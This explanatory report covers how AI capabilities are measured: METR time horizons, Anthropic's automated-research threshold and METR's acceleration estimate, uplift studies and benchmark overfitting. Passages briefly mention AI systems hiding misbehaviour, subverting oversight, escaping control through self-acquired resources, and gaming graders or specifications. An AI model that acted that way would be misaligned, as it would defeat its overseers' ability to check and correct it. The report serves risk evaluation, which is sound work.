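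The interval for Opus 4.6 is even wider because so few of the tasks were too hard for it. Cotra points out that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Without many tasks that a model nearly always fails, researchers cannot pin down the task length at which its success rate drops.

The intervals do not capture all the uncertainty about the curve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry of METR tried 11 other ways of fitting it. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 across the reasonable methods, and the 80% horizon varied by a factor of about two.

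In one experiment, Barry took Opus 4.6's record and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes into a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. METR's formula predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. The shallower curve falls below 80% too early and reaches 50% too late, which makes the 80% horizon too short and the 50% horizon too long. With the failures changed to successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

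The choice of tasks can matter even more. About 15% of the set is public, and when Barry left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven. The model had done extremely well on the five tasks from RE-Bench, whose solutions are public. This looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and a simple check found no sign of memorisation. Barry thinks a handful of tasks can shift the result this much on their own.

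METR had measured how long people take for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. A task listed at 40 hours could easily take 10 hours or 160. Errors among the longest tasks skew high, because a task is more likely to be in that group if its listed time is too long. Barry thinks correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by about 30%, but cannot rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

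*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis from November, found an error that could make METR's time horizons too short. METR excludes people's failed attempts, on the grounds that they often failed for irrelevant reasons. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. Including the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The human times could also be systematically wrong, for example if METR's professionals are slower than most. An error as large as the typical difference between two people in the data would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

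The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. This is because if all the human times are twice as long as they should be, all the horizons are too, and halving them lowers the line on the chart without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had introduced such an error by giving its hardest tasks to its best people. If so, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing even faster than the chart suggests. The check also did not vary the tasks. When METR changed them in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by a fifth.

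### Whether longer tasks are harder

The method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models using item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates a question's difficulty from which students answer it correctly. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

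The curve rises fairly steadily over most of the range, but it is almost flat between two and 30 minutes. In that stretch, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for a model. Improving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both appear as tenfold jumps on METR's chart.

To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their method beat the standard one on all 12 measures of accuracy, although most of the differences for individual models were too small to be sure of. Most of the gain came from models from the GPT-4 era, with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same results. The flat stretch therefore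 casts doubt on part of the chart's early climb, but little on the estimates for 2026.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that was not expressed in minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR may therefore be measuring general skill at these tasks very well and making errors only when it converts that skill into minutes. The conversion could go wrong again for longer tasks, such as those METR added the following month, because the re-analysis covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours and longer ones may not follow the same line.

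Time horizons can be very different outside software. Kwa reports that horizons for maths are similar to those for programming, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests this kind of work with 108 tasks, and two annotators estimated how long each would take a person. GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks in the shortest group, estimated at under 45 minutes, and none in the longest, estimated at about 2.7 to six hours. Longer tasks were clearly harder, but even the shortest group was well past the length at which the model's success rate drops below 50%.

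In some fields, task length is a poor predictor of AI success. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success on questions about videos. OpenAI found no link between price and AI success on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, even though expensive jobs should take longer, and Kwa still does not know why.

### Sudden or gradual gains

The broadest challenge comes from MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 17,000 workers' evaluations of AI's performance on over 3,000 tasks from across the labour market. They found that how long a task takes a person was a poor predictor of AI's success, and that AI was improving gradually on a wide range of tasks at once.

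METR's curve suggests a much more abrupt change. Suppose the horizon of the invented model, with β = 0.6, grows from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Its success rate on four-hour tasks would rise from 8% to 77%. The horizon would have to double six times, which would take less than two years at the current pace. In that time, someone whose job consists of four-hour tasks would see AI go from nearly useless to fairly competent.

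If task length hardly affects success (β = 0.1), the same growth instead raises success on four-hour tasks from 40% to 55%, and success on shorter and longer tasks by about as much. This is closer to what the MIT team found. The horizon also becomes almost meaningless when length matters this little, because an improvement from 50% to 55% on four-hour tasks would quadruple it, from four hours to 16.

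Both results may be right, since the tasks are so different. A long programming task often takes a long time because each step depends on the last. An office task can take four hours because there are forty similar forms to fill in, and METR would call that a short task done forty times. Grading may matter too, because code with one serious fault usually fails automated grading, while a worker may accept an imperfect letter.

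The MIT study is a better guide to how AI will affect ordinary jobs because it covers far more of them. METR's tasks are closer to the work AI companies do, so they are more useful to people worried about AI speeding up AI research. But a steep trend in programming may not apply to the rest of research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up mainly on measures of programming and maths, areas that companies have deliberately worked on and where programs can easily check the answers.

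### What forecasters can do with hours

Forecasters can predict horizons in hours and find out fairly soon whether they were wrong. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 and a 20% chance of it being above 40. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called the forecast much too conservative. By November the longest horizon was near the top of her range, though METR had changed the tasks.

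Measurements of task length can also provide evidence against forecasts of rapid progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought big new training runs might produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. They didn't, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) concluded that progress that year was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Forecasts can also be checked against the percentage of tasks solved on a benchmark, but only until the benchmark saturates.

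Exponential growth also makes errors in the measured horizon less serious. Suppose the leading horizon is now 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. It will reach 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, in a little over seven months. If the true horizon today is only 20 hours, it will get there 3.6 months later. An error in the doubling time matters more. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, going from 40 hours to 167 would take more than 14 months. Kwa's original extrapolation put the one-month milestone in 2030, which now looks late on either assumption.

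Barnes wanted a measure that rises in even steps, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability does. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Benchmark scores have no such unit, so they can show that one model is better than another but not how much better. The flat stretch between two and 30 minutes illustrates this problem.

Lewis's objection is strongest against claims that AI ability is accelerating, because those claims compare the sizes of different improvements. It is weaker against a prediction that models will complete month-long programming tasks by a certain date, because that prediction concerns only task length and is testable.

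Forecasters still have to be careful about what they infer from time horizons. METR's tasks have clear instructions and need no knowledge of a particular workplace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates much shorter horizons from companies' data on real work. Doubling the horizon also does not double the amount of work AI can take over. An agent that needs help half as often may need more help each time because its failures are more complicated.

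Very long horizons are hard even to define. People working on a three-year project talk to colleagues and get feedback from a manager, but METR's original tasks involve no conversation. Kwa says there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon means an AI could do such a project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback.

Extrapolations that far ahead also depend on whether the doubling time stays constant. The AI Futures Project, which has called METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI, uses it to model when AI will be able to automate coding. According to Kwa, changing that model's assumption about how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last can move the date from 2028 to 2050.

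## Threat relevance: deciding which capabilities matter for risk

If an AI system has a time horizon of one work week, whether an AI company or a government should respond depends on what harm the system could do with that ability. Threat relevance is how directly a measured capability bears on a specific route to serious harm. Skill at breaking into banks' computers has a lot of threat relevance, while skill at checking hotel bills has very little.

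Open Philanthropy made threat relevance a requirement in its 2025 call for better capability tests. Its 2023 call had also covered the replacement of people in common professions. The 2025 call, with grants of up to about $5 million, asked for benchmarks of four abilities: AI research and development, quickly mastering unfamiliar and hostile situations, undermining human oversight, and cyberattacks. Applicants who wanted to test another ability had to explain which catastrophe would require it. Open Philanthropy preferred tests of cyberattack to tests of general programming, and it liked tests of the steps of an attack that hold attackers back even more.

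Open Philanthropy wanted these tests because companies and governments had begun to rely on if-then commitments. For example, a company promises to pause training or improve its security if its models reach a certain level of ability. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on such a promise, but they need a test that shows when the condition has been met. Open Philanthropy thought existing tests could at best help rule out a danger. It asked for tasks that would take world-class experts days, so that a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could do serious harm.

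### From a threat to a test

Evaluators get from a catastrophe to something they can measure through a chain of assumptions. For AI research it looks roughly like this:

| Link | AI research as the example |
|---|---|
| Route to harm | AI speeds up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone is ready |
| Capability needed | Doing, or greatly speeding up, the work of a top research team |
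| Earlier capability | Doing well-defined research engineering |
| Test task | Making a small AI model train faster |
| Threshold for action | AI progress at twice its earlier pace, because of AI |

Faster AI research could plausibly cause harm, but it might not, because it would also bring AI's benefits forward. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, argue that the outcome depends a lot on which capabilities arrive first. If AI that can forecast attacks comes before AI that helps people make biological weapons, acceleration could leave the world safer. They worry that safety research will be harder to speed up than other AI research, because progress in it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Legislatures and retraining schemes may not speed up at all. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could limit the acceleration.

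A risk assessment that considers only full automation can miss earlier threats. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that it overlooked large speed-ups that come before full automation. A company whose researchers work several times faster with AI could get far ahead of its safety measures without replacing any researchers.

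Evaluators usually expect AI to master well-defined engineering before it can choose good research projects, and this is what they have seen so far. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The gap between the two abilities may not be large, though. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI sometimes beat human experts at predicting which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks.

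The test task is probably the weakest part. Having an agent train a new frontier model just to see whether it can would cost far too much. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a cheap substitute, in which the agent must train a small neural network to recognise pictures in a standard collection with 94% accuracy, as fast as possible, on a single chip. The post calls this "a far cry" from building the next generation of AI, but defends it as a well-defined problem that people have already done some work on without optimising it too aggressively.

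An agent can be excellent at programming and still speed up a laboratory only moderately. Suppose researchers spend half their time programming and AI makes that half instantaneous. They would then work twice as fast, but further improvements in programming wouldn't help, because the other half of their work would take as long as before. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks focus mainly on software engineering and test much less of the work of coming up with ideas and choosing between them. A low score on a small training task is therefore fairly good evidence that a model cannot automate AI research, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it can.

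### Which results would change a decision

A measurement matters if different results would lead someone to act differently. Before running a benchmark, an evaluator can write down what a company or government would do after a high score and after a low one. If the two answers are the same, the benchmark may still be interesting, but it doesn't help anyone manage a risk.

If the best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of broad office work, rose from 41% to 60%, Anthropic's safety staff would probably carry on as before. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Getting better at tasks such as making earbud animations would not trigger any of these thresholds.

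Autonomous resource acquisition means an agent getting money, computing power or other assets without a person's help. Open Philanthropy's call mentions it in connection with AI systems that escape human control, since such a system would have to support itself. If a test showed that an agent could build a profitable business alone, its developer could restrict its access to payment accounts, and cloud companies could check more carefully who was renting their computers. A low score is less useful, because an agent that is bad at running an online shop might still get money by breaking into accounts or persuading somebody to help, which a test of shopkeeping doesn't cover.

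AI research is a more useful capability to measure because the results affect many other decisions. Anthropic warns in its policy that automated AI research alone could make all the other dangers listed there develop very quickly. A company that expects this would want to strengthen its defences against weapons-making and sabotage before its models are good at either.

Evaluators also expect AI research to be automated early. Open Philanthropy gave several reasons to think AI will be better at AI research than at other research: experiments give quick feedback, little of the work is physical, training data is plentiful, and developers have a strong financial incentive to succeed. It proposed using AI research as a leading indicator for biology, chemistry and weapons development. Anthropic focuses its tests of automated research on AI for similar reasons and adds that the ability is easier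 to assess there. But if AI is unusually good at AI research, a high score will exaggerate its ability in a biology laboratory.

A labour ministry would answer the question about office work differently from a safety team. If AI were about to replace a large share of clerks, the ministry might expand unemployment insurance or stop paying for courses that train people for those jobs. Chan and colleagues list job losses that outpace retraining among the possible harms of faster AI progress, and no test of neural-network training would show how close those losses are.

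Broad measures can also catch mistakes in the chain. The models that Hong found to fall short of an employee's standard included the top two on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability, so it would have been wrong to infer from the index that these models could replace a research organisation's staff. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Finding out how many such systems exist outside AI companies requires measuring what ordinary organisations are handing over to AI.

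The case for putting AI research first is strongest for people whose job is to prevent catastrophes at AI companies. It is a poor reason to stop measuring automation in other jobs, which affects far more people and which those companies have less reason to track.

### Anthropic's threshold

Under the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, either of two things counts as crossing the threshold for automated research:

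- **Full replacement.** Anthropic's models could take over from all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
- **Dramatic acceleration.** AI progress has sped up greatly for reasons that likely relate to the automation of AI research.

For the second, Anthropic has to observe or expect progress at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff, computing power or general productivity, and the trend must plausibly lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic had already rewritten the definition in April, after readers found the previous wording unclear.

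"Double the rate" is more demanding than it sounds. Anthropic's policy gives an example in which the computing power used for training triples each year, and so does algorithmic efficiency, the amount of ability that developers get from the same computing power. Together they give a ninefold improvement. Double the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

If computing power still only triples, algorithmic progress has to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 ÷ 3), which would have taken three years at the old pace.

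Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

To triple the pace with no extra computing power, labour has to become nine times as productive. Because the inputs are uncertain, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She raises her guess for today to about ten, since researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster. A tenfold gain here is as if each researcher had ten working days for every calendar day, rather than became a team of ten.

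No task benchmark can show by itself that a company has crossed the threshold, because the threshold concerns how fast the company's models have improved over several generations, and why, while a score measures only what one model can do on one set of tasks. When METR (2026) examined Claude Opus 5.5, it asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while the model was being built. METR had ten working days of access and five test tasks, including a race to train a small language model on a budget. Those tasks bear on the first question, but testing the finished model could not settle the second. METR also warned that its work was not meant to verify any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

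Crossing the threshold would change what people do less than one might expect. Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and outside review of its risk reports, but it had already launched the security projects by April, so crossing the threshold would not start them. Its recommendations for the whole industry go much further. For example, it recommends that developers be able to argue strongly that even a malicious chief executive could not use their models to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, because careful companies would fall behind careless ones. A clear result would still matter to governments deciding whether to make such measures compulsory.

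### What METR found at Anthropic

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the study for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about 15 of the company's employees and studied its internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

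METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. This range reflects the staff's judgement of all the evidence, most of which outsiders cannot check.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' scores, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors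 do.

Lewis's objection to claims of acceleration applies to this index too, since ten points on it may not represent the same improvement in 2026 as in 2024. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and called that estimate substantially uncertain. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a different use of computing power might. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, and the company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model close to Cotra's:

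pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Tripling the pace takes more than a sevenfold increase in labour if computing power stays constant, but only a threefold increase if computing power for experiments also triples. Tadepalli calculates that accounting for the growth in computing power brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. Anthropic's threshold treats extra computing power as an alternative explanation for faster progress, even when the company buys it because AI has made its researchers faster. Separating the effects of computing power from those of AI would help someone deciding whether to limit what AI companies spend on experiments, but it is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know how soon the next model will arrive.

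Readers cannot resolve this from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. Cotra, who works at METR but neither contributed to the assessment nor saw the full version, notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. She still thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

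Both positions are defensible because the central estimate is almost exactly two and the plausible range extends well to either side. A threshold at a factor of 1.2 or five would have made the result clearer, but the lower one would have called for action on weaker evidence and the higher one would have left less time to act.

### Whether the warning came early enough

An earlier capability is useful as a warning only if people can notice it, agree on what it means, and respond before the dangerous one arrives. The events of 2026 are the best available test of whether people can do this, and they are not very reassuring.

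Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but estimated the speedup at less than double. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete task-based tests were beginning to saturate. The tests were therefore becoming less informative around the time when it mattered how much AI was speeding up research.

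According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was more equivocal. Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

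In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is about how long time horizons take to double at the current pace.

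So the warning may well have come before the danger, as intended, but reached the public late. Nobody knows how much time remains. Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which each speed-up leads to another, implies superintelligence within a year. The number it starts from is uncertain, but even a few years might not be enough to build security that could withstand the best-resourced states, roughly the level Anthropic recommends for the industry at this threshold.

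Outsiders who test only released models will get even less warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the public models alone are consistent with one jump and otherwise steady progress, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Kinniment and colleagues based METR's regular November update on public models, so even flawless tests would lag behind the models companies already use. Forecasters did not make up for the delay. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

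### Measuring how much faster people work

Companies could get earlier evidence by measuring how much their own researchers gain from AI. The easiest way is to ask them. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally estimate a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which is close to the ten times she calculated herself. But such estimates have a poor record. METR's review of the February risk report found that Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the survey was small and its questions were too coarse. The report had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

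Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how easily people can misunderstand claims about how much AI increases productivity. It asks whether Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI and having employees who, without AI, could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. It considers a gain that large very unlikely. An employee who reports a fourfold gain may mean only that some programming tasks now take a quarter of the time.

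Output is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, and says that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) argues that the gain is still large if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Under that condition, every standard economic model that Kwa tried gives a gain of more than two times for researchers from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions, and the condition is a demanding one because AI can easily write fifty lines where a person would have written ten.

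An uplift study avoids both problems by timing people as they work with different tools. METR had tried this with software developers, who submitted their own tasks and then had to do some of them without AI. By February 2026, developers were holding back the tasks they most wanted AI's help with (METR, 2026). One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Without those tasks, a study will tend to underestimate how much AI helps.

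METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of a design that avoids this problem. Every participant had to speed up the same fine-tuning script (a program that further trains an existing model) as much as possible, so they could not choose an easier task. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, so nobody had to work without AI, and allowed eight hours of active human work.

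With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight:

8 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 1.8

This means that people reached the same result 1.8 times as fast with the newer model as with the older one. Because both groups had AI, the figure does not measure the speedup over working without it, which could be much larger.

The ratio also depends on when measurement stops. Suppose the Opus 4.6 group had cut the script's running time from 60 minutes to 21 in the first four hours and to 20 in the next four. A newer model that helped participants reach 20 minutes in four hours would count as doubling their speed, even though their script would run only one minute faster than the Opus 4.6 group's at that point. When progress slows like this, a large difference in time can correspond to a small difference in results.

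METR presented the pilot as an early trial of the method, and one task cannot represent AI research. The participants had a single number to reduce and did not have to decide whether the script was worth optimising. Still, the design matches the threshold more closely than a benchmark of AI working alone, because it measures what researchers accomplish with AI. METR could repeat it with each new model, though it would need new tasks once participants could no longer make the script faster.

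### Metrics that benchmarks leave out

Chan and colleagues made their proposal in March 2026, months before METR's assessment. They wanted companies to collect figures on how they actually use AI in research, and on whether people can still oversee the results. Some of what they would track is simple bookkeeping, and some would require special studies:

| Metric | What it could help to show | Who would track or receive it |
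|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people have moved from doing research to checking AI's work | Companies |
| Research headcount | Whether companies still need as many people | Companies, with outside estimates |
| Share of research spending that goes to capital | Whether computers are taking over from staff | Companies, with confidential reports to governments |
| How companies divide their computing power | How much goes into experiments | Companies, governments and outside researchers |
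| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How much control people have handed over | Companies and governments |
| Incidents in which AI subverts oversight | Whether automated research is getting out of hand | Companies and governments |

They also recommend keeping benchmarks, staff surveys and randomised comparisons of people and AI. Companies could run these separately for safety research and for the rest of AI research, to see whether one is advancing faster than the other.

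Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow the gap, because AI agents leave detailed records and can be monitored without objection. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can review, and because researchers who stop writing code may lose the ability to spot mistakes in it. A capability benchmark cannot distinguish these cases, because a company that checks everything its agents do could get the same score as one that checks nothing.

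None of the metrics is reliable alone. A company that is automating quickly could still increase its headcount because it is growing. But if AI were making more of the important decisions and reviewers were also finding more faults in its work, managers would have a strong reason to slow down or hire more reviewers. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could give the most sensitive figures to auditors or governments in confidence, perhaps as totals for the whole industry.

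Regular figures on computing power would also help with the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration. Tadepalli's explanation becomes more likely if the computing power used for experiments grew much faster than before, while METR's 80% looks better supported if it stayed close to its old trend.

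## Ease of optimisation: what lets developers improve against a benchmark

A test that shows evaluators how close an AI system is to doing dangerous work can also show its developers whether their latest change helped. How much they learn from it depends on how many changes they can try. An iterable benchmark is one on which developers can test many changes cheaply and quickly, with clear feedback. Six features matter most:

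| Feature | Easy to iterate on | Hard to iterate on |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per run | A few dollars of computing | $50 to $150 per project, as on the Remote Labor Index |
| Speed | Results within the hour | One to two weeks, as for a full METR evaluation |
| Noise | Thousands of tasks, so small gains show up | Seven tasks, as in RE-Bench |
| Detail of feedback | A score and a full record for every task | One overall number |
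| Access | Public tasks that anyone can run | Private tasks that only the test-maker can run |
| Grading | A program | Three people and a majority vote |

Money is often the smallest obstacle to optimising against a benchmark. If a developer had all 240 projects of the Remote Labor Index and tested 100 versions of an agent on them at $50 per project, the computing would cost $1.2 million. That is little for a large AI company. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing power for research in 2026. Human grading would be harder to scale. If three evaluators each spent the usual 11 minutes on each of the 24,000 results, they would need 13,200 hours in total, or more than six years of full-time work for one person, whereas a program could grade the same number of spreadsheets in an afternoon.

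### Picking the best of many versions

Developers can optimise against a benchmark by choosing among versions of a model, by tuning the harness, or by training the model on the tasks or close copies of them.

A company can improve its benchmark score by choosing between versions of a model, which takes no insight into the tasks. It usually finishes development with several candidates, trained with slightly different data or settings, and has to release one. It can run the benchmark on all of them and pick the one that scores highest, but that score will be partly luck.

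Suppose the benchmark has 200 tasks and every version has a true pass rate of 50%, meaning that it would pass half of an endless supply of similar tasks. The standard error, roughly the typical distance between a version's score and its true pass rate, is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.035, or 3.5 points

If the errors are independent, the best of 100 such scores will on average be about 2.5 standard errors too high:

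50% + (2.5 × 3.5 points) ≈ 59%

The developer sees a nine-point improvement even though all the versions are equally good. On 200 fresh tasks, the top-scoring version should fall back to about 50%.

The winner's score becomes more inflated as developers compare more versions, but the increase slows. The best of ten versions scores about 5.4 points too high, and the best of 1,000 about 11.5 points too high. The number of tasks matters more. On a benchmark of 20 tasks, which Open Philanthropy's 2023 call would have accepted, the best of 100 equally good versions would look about 28 points better than it is.

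Real versions of a model usually pass and fail many of the same tasks, so their errors are not independent. If the correlation between the errors is 0.75, the nine points shrink to between four and five. Real versions also differ in ability. If their true pass rates vary as much as chance makes their scores vary, the top scorer of 100 will score about 12.5 points above the average, and about half of that lead will reflect greater ability. Picking the top scorer can therefore give a company both a better model and an exaggerated score.

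Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer, let some companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they liked best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta was testing there shortly before it launched Llama 4. Google had ten, and university laboratories had none.

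Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to measure how much a second try could raise a score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap is consistent with chance. Anyone who can submit two copies and hide the worse result can therefore get a higher score without a better model. When the team submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, the scores were 38 points apart, with nine models ranked between them.

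Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had an interest in the outcome because its own models were on the site. The team could not see the scores of Meta's hidden versions, so the study shows that Meta could have gained from the practice but does not measure how much it did. Their simulation does not give a consistent estimate either, because the paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

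However, heavy reuse does not always spoil a test. By 2019 computer scientists had spent almost ten years tuning their programs on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every program was less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

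Newer programs tended to lose less accuracy than older ones on the new test images. The best program on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, while AlexNet, a much older one, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The rankings hardly changed. If the programs had been fitting the quirks of the old images, the newest should have lost the most, because their designers had had the most chances to tune them. CIFAR-10 is small enough for many more groups to experiment on, yet Recht and colleagues found no more overfitting there than on ImageNet. They concluded that accuracy probably fell because the new images were slightly harder.

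Test size may explain some of this. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, so the standard error of a score is only about 0.2 points, and the best of 100 equally good programs would score about half a point too high. Luck can raise the top score much more on agent benchmarks with a few hundred tasks.

### Goodhart's law

People often explain such problems with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong. ImageNet was a target for nearly a decade and remained a good measure of which program was better.

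The popular version also lumps together several ways in which a measure can fail. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish four, which are easy to illustrate with a benchmark of accounts tasks:

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also means choosing good luck | The best of 100 equal agents seems nine points better than it is |
| Extremal | A link between score and ability breaks down at extreme scores | Agents that score 50% are better at office work than agents that score 30%, but one trained up to 99% has mostly learned the habits of one invented firm |
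| Causal | Developers improve something that usually goes with the ability but does not produce it | Good clerks tend to write clear notes, but teaching an agent to write clear notes does not improve its sums |
| Adversarial | Someone with a stake in the score exploits the gap between score and ability | A developer trains an agent to produce whatever file the grading program will accept |

Testing on new tasks is a good way to correct for lucky scores, but it helps much less when the grading program is faulty. A program that accepted an empty spreadsheet for March will also accept one for April.

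### Tuning the harness

Developers can also raise scores by changing the software around the model without changing the model itself. The best-documented case is *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), which tests how well agents learn unfamiliar puzzle games and is not an automation benchmark. The games come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score depends on how many moves the agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. An agent that completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline gets 100%.

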